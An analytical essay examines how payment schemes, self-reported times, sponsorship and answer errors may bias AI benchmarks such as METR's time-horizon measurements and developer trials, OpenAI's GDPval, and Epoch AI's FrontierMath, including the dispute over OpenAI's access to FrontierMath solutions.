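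METR's best existing check on stalling is probably a test it ran to see whether differences in ability mattered. Kwa and colleagues took the tasks with at least two baselines and repeated the analysis with only the fastest time for each, then with only the slowest. The fastest attempt is the least likely to contain deliberate delay, so their finding that the results were largely robust to such changes is reassuring about the trend. It is less reassuring about the horizons themselves, because with a spread of 0.78 the fastest of four people typically takes less than half the usual time.

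### Unfamiliar code or slow work

Witkin also cites an experiment from METR's paper in which contractors took five to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. METR chose five recent issues, or requests for a fix or change, from one of its internal code repositories. It compared the times of the engineers who maintained the code with those of contract baseliners, and the maintainers scored the solutions as they would any proposed change (a pull request). METR reported contractor times for four pieces of work:

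| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 (on a slight variant) |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The ratios vary by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is between 64 and 93 minutes in every case. The highest ratios are largely due to the maintainers finishing those jobs so quickly. The extra time is about what one would expect if contractors needed an hour or so to learn unfamiliar code. Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners often lacked knowledge of the tools involved and had questions such as "what is DVC?"

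An hour of deliberate delay would also add about an hour. The two groups differed in both how well they knew the code and how METR paid them, so we can't tell from the times alone whether unfamiliarity or deliberate delay added the time. Two other results in the paper make unfamiliarity more likely.

METR had baseliners attempt six problems from SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had estimated how long each would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The four problems estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. If hourly pay generally made people work slowly, these longer problems should have overrun too, though there were only two of them.

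The AI systems' performance also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes, but none of the three AI systems METR tried completed it in about 30 runs. The contractor's 93 minutes better reflected how hard the job was for an outsider, which suggests that the contractor didn't spend most of that time stalling.

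The five-to-18-fold gap shouldn't be applied to METR's main task suite, because METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge. But METR accepts that its recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need in their day job, and it suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Witkin's practical warning still holds. If a task timed at five hours would take a well-informed engineer one hour, an AI system that completes it has replaced one hour of that engineer's work.

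Witkin also argues that the trend is unreliable. Specialists might complete the long tasks much faster but the short ones in about the same time, in which case the true doubling time would be longer than METR reports. METR's small samples suggest the opposite, since unfamiliarity seems to add a fixed amount of time, which matters most on short tasks. Suppose every recorded length includes five minutes of reading instructions. A ten-minute task and an eight-hour task then appear to be 5.6 doublings apart, but the actual work differs by 6.6. Removing the overhead would make progress look faster. Witkin could still be right about tasks where a specialist knows a shortcut that saves most of a day, and ten timings are too few to rule that out.

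In the comments on Transformer, one reader welcomed Witkin's prediction that differently paid baseliners would be faster, and urged him to write down several such predictions for METR or another group to test. Witkin said he would consider it. He maintained that the chart is so noisy that it should persuade people only that AI is improving at software engineering. That seems too strong. He argues that nobody could calculate confidence intervals for the human times, partly because the same people attempted several tasks. But statisticians have standard ways of handling repeated measurements from one person, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis carried uncertainty in the human times through to the results. Recruitment from one professional network is harder to correct for.

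### The human time horizon

METR can fit its success curve to people as well as to AI systems. Because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of about eight hours. The fitted curve gave about 1.5 hours, the recorded task length at which baseliners had an even chance of success. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme.

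*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for using the human curve anyway. It objects that a fixed 50% standard is unrelated to human reliability, which also falls as tasks get longer. It therefore defines the horizon as the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than METR's baseliners. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the baseliners, and its success rate stays above theirs for tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. On this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period.

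The crossing point comes from setting the two curves equal:

log t* = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

Here t* is the task length at which the curves cross, h₁ and β₁ are the AI system's horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are those of the baseliners. When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so tiny changes in the other values change t* enormously. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a slope of 0.40 compared with 0.38 for the baseliners, t* is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

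The essay warns against taking that number literally and tests how much its results depend on the baseliners. METR's curve gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people could manage 50%, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes. Whether the model outperformed people on long tasks or only on tasks of up to about half an hour therefore depends on how many of the failures came from people who could have succeeded but had little reason to persist. The stronger baseline has less effect on the essay's projected date for AI to overtake people at every task length, which moves from September to December 2026.

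Early quitting therefore makes AI look less capable on METR's standard measure, because it shortens the recorded task lengths. But it makes AI look better in a direct comparison of success rates, because people appear less reliable.

### The likely direction of the bias

For long tasks with baselines, the recorded lengths are probably too short when judged against METR's own standard of a skilled contractor with little background knowledge. Leaving out failed attempts makes them shorter. If counting failures should raise horizons by 28–47%, as ErnestScribbler found, hourly pay would have to lengthen the successful times by the same proportion to cancel the effect, and nobody has shown that it lengthened them at all. The 28–47% may be too high, however, if many of the failures give no information about the task.

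Recorded times for short tasks are more likely to be too long. Few people fail these tasks, so leaving out failures changes little, and reading the instructions takes up a large share of the time. People can also stall for longer relative to the length of the task. If short tasks are recorded as too long and long ones as too short, the true trend is somewhat faster than the recorded one.

The 66 tasks that take seconds are an exception, because METR's own employees timed them rather than hourly contractors. If hourly pay made all the contractors' times 50% too long and the employees' times were correct, the measured horizon would grow by an extra 0.58 doublings as AI systems moved from the employee-timed tasks to the contractor-timed ones. There are 11.7 recorded doublings between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3, so correcting for this would raise the paper's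 doubling time only from 207 days to about 218.

None of this shows the direction of any bias for tasks over eight hours, most of which have estimated lengths. METR's researchers based those estimates partly on similar tasks with successful baselines, so errors in the baselines can carry over into the estimates. Other estimates drew on QA runs, some of which may have come through the task bounty.

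### Other ways to pay

A flat fee would remove the reward for slowness, but METR would have to set it before knowing how long the task takes. If METR paid the fee whatever the outcome, people could submit a poor answer after ten minutes and collect it. If it paid only for success, few people would risk a day on a hard task. Based on the human curve, baseliners have about a 30% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task. METR's scheme pays them roughly $920 on average for such a task, excluding the speed bonus. To match that average, a fee paid only for success would have to be about $3,070.

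METR could instead pay for a fixed block of time and add a speed bonus. A baseliner might receive $800 for an eight-hour block. They could leave as soon as they succeeded, but they would get nothing if they left early without a solution. Taking an extra hour would then earn them nothing and make the bonus less likely. They would also have less reason to quit, because they would lose the whole $800. However, METR would have to pay for hours that nobody worked. If successful baseliners finished in five hours on average, their base pay would cost 60% more than it does now.

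For RE-Bench, METR gave everyone eight hours to get the best score they could, instead of measuring how long they took. The average score of people who worked between seven and nine hours became the standard that an AI system had to reach. Working slowly can't lengthen the task under this design, but it can lower the average score, which makes the standard easier for AI to meet.

METR could measure the effect of hourly pay by randomly assigning baseliners to hourly pay or paid blocks on the same tasks. If the natural log of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.78, METR would need about 30 successful attempts in each group to detect a 50% difference in time at two standard errors, and nearly 150 to detect a 20% difference. For two-hour tasks at $150 an hour, the 60 successful attempts needed to detect a 50% difference would cost about $18,000, plus pay for failed attempts.

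## People who supply tasks and time their own work: METR's developer trials and GDPval

METR's baseliners worked on tasks METR gave them. In other evaluations, the same person supplies the task, does the work and reports how long it took. The tasks are more realistic because they come from real jobs, but that person has more ways to influence the result. METR used this approach in two trials that tested whether AI tools make programmers faster. OpenAI used a version of it in GDPval, which compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations.

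### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each job.

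The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a code reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour for up to about 40 hours.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economics experts had predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38% less.

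### Why hourly pay need not bias the comparison

Hourly pay rewards slow work, as it did for METR's baseliners, but here METR wanted a ratio of two times and not the length of a task. It fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the reported time, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is random variation. AI's estimated effect on completion time is e^β − 1. If developers stretch every task by the same factor k, log T rises by log k in both groups, so the constant α rises by log k and β stays the same.

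Adding the same number of minutes to every task would make the effect look smaller. With 20 extra minutes on each, times of 100 and 119 minutes become 120 and 139, so a 19% slowdown becomes 16%.

Hourly pay could create a false slowdown only if developers padded their AI-allowed tasks more than the others. If AI had cut times by 20%, as developers believed, they would have had to stretch the AI-allowed tasks by 49% more than the others to produce METR's result. They had some opportunity to pad these tasks by leaving the clock running while an AI system wrote code, and one mentioned spending such waits on Twitter. But in the recordings that METR analysed in detail, waiting for AI took up only about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks.

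The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their reports. But they expected AI to help, and reports biased towards that expectation would have hidden a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues checked the developers' reported times against the length of their screen recordings. They found a slowdown of 25% using the recordings and 24% using the reports for the same tasks. Misreporting therefore did not noticeably favour either the tasks where AI was allowed or those where it was forbidden, though a recording can't show whether someone is working slowly on purpose. METR labelled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the total working time. It found three uses of AI in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, and it excluded one developer entirely for widespread cheating.

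The limit on paid hours also reduced the incentive to work slowly. A developer with 40 hours of tasks could earn $6,000 at any speed, and working faster meant getting more done on their own project. But developers averaged only about 31 hours, so some could have earned more by working more slowly. METR considered paying a bonus for each completed task, but worried that developers would split jobs into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

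Pay can also affect who takes part and which tasks they bring. Random assignment can't correct for those choices because they come before it. Becker and colleagues warned that people who relied heavily on AI might avoid a study that took it away for half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for that reason. Leaving out tasks could matter a great deal, because AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast it would save at least a third of the time.

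### The tasks developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. By then, more developers were using coding agents, which can carry out whole jobs with little supervision. In a February update covering more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones.

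METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

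METR let developers choose their tasks, so they could honestly hold some back. They did so because they valued AI, not necessarily because they wanted a particular result, and this made AI look less useful than it was. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up.

The pay cut made holding back more attractive. Suppose a developer plans to do a task anyway, and it would take *a* hours with AI or *n* hours without. If they submit it to the trial, they have an even chance of having to do it without AI, so on average they work (n − a)/2 extra hours. At an hourly rate *r*, their average pay is r(n + a)/2. For each extra hour of work, they therefore receive

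r(n + a)/(n − a) dollars

For the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, this comes to $61 at the new rate and $183 at the old one. An experienced programmer might well refuse $61. For a task that takes eight hours with AI and ten without, it is $450 even at the new rate. So the developers had the least reason to submit the tasks where AI helped most, and the pay cut weakened that reason further. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection and that lower pay contributed, but both changed between the trials, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

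The survey measured how many developers withheld tasks, but METR doesn't know how much AI would have helped with those tasks. Suppose developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI cut the time on the rest by 4%. If AI would have halved the time on the withheld tasks, the overall reduction would be 16%. If it would have cut their time by nine-tenths, as in the developer's example, the overall reduction would be 39%. Both figures come from averaging on the logarithmic scale that METR used in the first trial.

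An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speed-up. Its author deliberately chose values that favoured a large effect and does not present the figure as a best guess.

Coding agents also made the reported times less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Hourly pay could bias this trial more easily than the first, because a developer can charge for the time an agent spends working only on tasks that allow AI. METR doesn't report that anyone did so.

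METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent AI models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR could set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back, but they would no longer be doing their own work on code they know well. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI.

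Questionnaires avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but they rely on people's beliefs about their own work. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined. METR suspects its staff had in mind the gap it had found between developers' beliefs and its measurements. METR's first developer trial, run around March 2025, found a slowdown, though it involved different people and measured time rather than value.

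### How professionals wrote and timed GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with at least 30 for each. Professionals based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI required them to have at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. For each task, the writer supplied a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals then compared the writer's product with an AI model's, without labels showing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and based its main results on them.

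The task writers reported how long each task takes in real life. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, several reviewers from the same occupation independently checked these times and corrected errors, though some of the times may still be too long or too short. The reviewers do not appear to have timed themselves doing the tasks, so they could judge the reported times only from experience.

OpenAI promoted most of its reviewers from among the task writers who consistently wrote good tasks. The best reviewers then helped select and train others. The reviewers knew the work, but they may have shared the writers' assumptions about what makes a task good and how long it should take. OpenAI's researchers regularly checked the tasks that reviewers had approved.

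Patwardhan and colleagues say only that OpenAI paid the writers well, so it is unclear whether longer tasks earned them more. Even with a flat fee, a writer would want OpenAI to accept the task and might hope to become a reviewer. OpenAI also used its models to flag tasks that seemed too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. Writers therefore had a reason to offer substantial tasks, which does no harm, and perhaps to overstate how long small ones take.

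They also had a reason to polish their work more than they would on the job. This would make AI look worse, because its output would be compared with unusually careful work. Overstated times would make AI look better, because they would exaggerate the time it saves. OpenAI did not measure either effect.

### Which claims depend on the reported times

OpenAI's claims about speed and cost depend on how long the professionals took, but the share of comparisons that AI wins does not. For the 220 published tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average professional time at 404 minutes and the cost at $361, based on median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much.

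Those figures leave out the time a person needs to check the output and redo the task if it isn't good enough. OpenAI also calculated the speed-up when a professional tries the model once and then does the task themselves if necessary:

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

H is the professional's time, M is the model's time, R is the time to review its output, and w is the chance that the output is good enough. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes and w is 39%. The resulting speed-up is only 1.12. If the professional keeps retrying the model until the output is good enough, the speed-up is wH/(M + R), or 1.39.

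OpenAI measured review time with software while graders worked, but took H from the writers' reports. The table shows how GPT-5's results change with H if everything else stays the same.

| Average professional time | Model alone | One try, then redo if needed | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 269 minutes, if reports are 50% too long | 60 times as fast | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 404 minutes, as in OpenAI's calculation | 90 times as fast | 1.12 | 1.39 |
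| 569 minutes, OpenAI's other average | 127 times as fast | 1.24 | 1.96 |

If the writers overstated their times by more than 39%, neither way of working with GPT-5 would save time. The cost savings would disappear if the overstatement reached about 63%. OpenAI notes that its formula may undervalue the model, since people improve their instructions after a failed attempt, but also that the formula doesn't account for disastrous mistakes.

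The last row of the table comes from a discrepancy in the paper, which elsewhere gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they asked professionals to rate how long each task would take, so the higher figure may be an average of those ratings. In that case, the raters thought the tasks took longer than the times OpenAI used in its speed calculation, which would be mild evidence that the writers didn't exaggerate.

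OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The news aggregator Briefly quotes the company as saying that the model worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and for less than 1% of the cost. If the human times behind that comparison were 50% too long, the model would have worked at more than about seven times their speed and for less than 1.5% of the cost. It would still be much faster and cheaper, but whether it saves an employer time depends on how long people spend reviewing and redoing its work.

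### OpenAI as sponsor and subject

OpenAI designed and paid for GDPval, and used it to test its own products. The company benefits if AI looks useful for office work, and more so if its own models look best. When OpenAI released GDPval, its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that workers could now hand some of their work to AI, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that another organisation built.

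OpenAI reported that a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came first in the original GDPval comparison, matching or beating the professionals on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI hid the source of each piece of work from the graders (*blinding*), which gave some protection against favouritism. But a grader with a preference could have guessed which model they were judging, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes named itself.

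OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues disclose that it agreed less well with human graders on output from OpenAI's stronger models. They also cite research showing that AI models tend to favour their own answers. They recommend human grading and used it for their main results.

OpenAI models' scores against professionals on GDPval rose quickly. BusinessGhana reports 13.7% for the older GPT-4o, counting ties. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which Aigazine says also includes ties. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists results on dozens of tests but not on GDPval.

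Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, still uses the tasks, but it rates the models against each other instead of against the professionals' work. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the company's ranking with a rating of 1890. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the company's version of GDPval as a test outside its main index. These ratings don't depend on the professionals' reported times, but they also don't measure how far the newest models are ahead of or behind people.

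### Who checked the time

METR could check its developers' reported times against screen recordings, while OpenAI had only other professionals' judgments of whether a time seemed right. OpenAI needed an independent check more, because it compared people's reported times with an AI's measured times. Any exaggeration by the task writers therefore increases the apparent speed-up. METR compared the same people's times with and without AI, so an exaggeration common to both sets of times would cancel out.

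The recordings covered only the tasks that developers submitted, so they did not protect METR from the bias that spoiled its second trial. GDPval's writers also chose which parts of their work to turn into tasks. OpenAI made them classify each task against an official list of what people in their occupation do, which encouraged variety but would not reveal whether they preferred their most impressive projects.

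OpenAI could still check the times with a *back-check*, an independent repeat of a sample of measurements. It would pay other professionals to do some of the published tasks while software timed them. If GDPval's times are as noisy as METR's estimates, about 41 tasks would be enough to detect a 39% exaggeration at two standard errors. At OpenAI's average of $361 per task, that would cost about $15,000. But the second group would need extra time to understand someone else's work, as METR's contractors did with unfamiliar code. Unless OpenAI measured that extra time separately, the slower times could make an exaggerated report look accurate.

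## FrontierMath, whose contributors did not know who was paying

OpenAI built GDPval under its own name, but it paid Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI was paying for the work and could read most of what they had written.

### How the funding became public

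Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical help. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement.

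Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of the launch of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

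In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong that nobody had told FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's funding. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the benchmark under agreements to keep the problems secret, and the contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

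The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not tell all contributors about the funding. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports Besiroglu's explanation that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. But Epoch AI's fuller statement adds that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who asked.

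### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a *holdout set* that Epoch AI kept back so that it could test models independently. Epoch AI planned a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's apology described this set as if it were already in use, but the later statement said that Epoch AI was still finalising it, so OpenAI had published o3's record score before the main safeguard was ready. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on the holdout.

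OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement covered only training. A company can also gain from a test by trying several versions of a model on it and keeping the best. If ten versions each had a true success rate of 25%, the luckiest could be expected to score up to about 29% on 250 problems. That effect is too small to explain o3's jump from 2%, but a company that used the problems to guide months of development could gain more.

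Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to train the model, but OpenAI had not replied by the time of publication. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted OpenAI to disclose how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Nobody quoted in the dispute produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on it.

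### What the contributors lost

Even if OpenAI never misused the problems, Epoch AI denied contributors an informed choice by not telling them who was paying. Some people who worry about fast AI progress will help build a test that warns the public, but would refuse to help build one that a developer can use privately to improve its models. Others might accept modest pay from a non-profit but ask a large company for more. A holdout set protects the accuracy of the scores but doesn't address either group's concern.

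Disclosure could also have changed the benchmark by changing who wrote it. If the mathematicians most worried about AI had left, the remaining writers would have been more favourable to AI developers on average, but they would have agreed to contribute knowing who was paying.

Epoch AI's best defence for taking OpenAI's money is that expert mathematics is expensive. Its job advertisements reportedly offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, or $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems before staff costs. Without OpenAI, there might have been no benchmark, or a much smaller one. This is a good reason to accept a sponsor with a stake in the results, but not to keep the sponsor secret from contributors.

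### Paying for problems that AI could not solve

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems, which Epoch AI sorted into three tiers, from undergraduate level to research suitable for an advanced graduate student. The advertised terms leave unclear whether "quality" included difficulty. If it did, writers could earn up to about three times as much for a harder problem.

For Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. If all 50 problems earned the reward, the total was $375,000. OpenAI's role was public by then.

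To finish the set, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025. They worked in groups of six and found ten problems that the model could not solve. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, each responsible for a field. One was the number theorist Ken Ono, who was also a paid consultant to Epoch AI. He tried to write problems himself, and o4-mini solved one of them in about ten minutes.

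METR's bounty depended partly on hours that the writer's own tester reported. A Tier 4 writer could not earn more by exaggerating a problem's difficulty, because o4-mini either solved the problem or didn't. But a writer could target o4-mini's weaknesses rather than write deep mathematics. This would make Tier 4 harder for o4-mini than for an equally good model from another company, which is the opposite of what a sponsor favoring its own model would want.

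The payment rule also let through problems with wrong answers. Epoch AI marks a model's final answer against a recorded one, so a model that solves a faulty problem correctly still fails. Suppose a share *e* of submitted problems have a wrong recorded answer, and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones. If it never hits on a wrong recorded answer by chance, the share of faulty problems among those it fails is

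e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

If 10% of submitted problems are faulty and the model solves 20% of the sound ones, the faulty ones make up 12% of its failures. If it solves 80% of the sound ones, the faulty ones make up 36%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as models improve, even if the writers make no more mistakes.

Writers can also overestimate a problem's difficulty by honest mistake. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

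The tiers were an uncertain guide to what AI systems find hard. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, points out that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems and 32% of all problems in OpenAI's own test. The author suspects that many problems needed less creativity than their tier implied, because it is hard to write creative problems with answers that a computer can check. A contributor replied that the problems varied greatly in how easily a model could guess the answer. In Epoch AI's own tests, however, a version of o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

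### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and had people check them. It released a revised benchmark on 12 June. The changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* affected 42% of all problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
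|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The $7,500 reward can't be the main cause of these errors, since they were at least as common in the tiers that didn't offer it. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others. Writers paid to defeat a model may have submitted more problems that couldn't be fixed. Research-level problems may also be harder to fix. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

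The errors made AI look weaker. If a third of the recorded answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 67%. Before the review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the share of problems GPT-5 had solved at least once levelled off below 50% over 32 runs. Faulty problems probably accounted for part of this plateau, which readers could take as a limit of the model.

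OpenAI also helped pay for the correction. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the company as the sponsor of a FrontierMath data audit in 2026. Replacing wrong answers will usually raise scores, which benefits a developer. Using AI to find the errors could add another bias, because an AI reviewer is more likely to flag an answer that differs from its own than a wrong answer that matches it. Human review of the flagged answers can catch false alarms, but not errors that were never flagged.

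### Testing the original suspicion

If access to the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. For Tier 4, Epoch AI held back the questions as well as the solutions.

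| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had solutions | Solved in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI correctly concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but the Tier 4 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as unlikely as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier for AI, which could have hidden a modest advantage from access. The three Tier 4 results also come from the same 48 problems, so they aren't three independent tests.

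In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. There were so few held-out problems that the 95% interval runs from about 5 points lower to 25 points higher.

Testing a rival's model on the same two groups would correct for any difference in their difficulty. The quantity to calculate is

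(O₁ − O₂) − (R₁ − R₂)

Here O₁ is the OpenAI model's success rate on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and O₂ is its success rate on the problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. R₁ and R₂ are the rival's success rates on the same two sets. A result clearly above zero would suggest that access to the solutions had helped OpenAI.

The errors that Epoch AI corrected in 2026 could provide a more direct test. A model that had memorised the solutions would sometimes repeat a wrong recorded answer that no sound reasoning leads to. Epoch AI could compare how often OpenAI's models did this on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions it did not have. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one encouraging case, involving a public problem that contained a mistake. Several models correctly answered the problem as misstated, which suggests they worked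 it out rather than recalled the intended answer.

None of these tests used the version of o3 that scored 25.2%. OpenAI ran that test itself. It also tested o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computing power or a different set of problems. Glazer read the records of o3-mini's high-scoring run and found very long reasoning in which the model often caught its own mistakes. That looks more like solving problems than remembering them, although the records are from o3-mini, not o3.

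Later models reached scores like o3's without special access. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 when Epoch AI tested it, and Google had neither the problems nor the solutions. This makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show how o3 got its score a year earlier.

By September 2026 AI systems had, between them, solved every Tier 4 problem. OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems left after the revision. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

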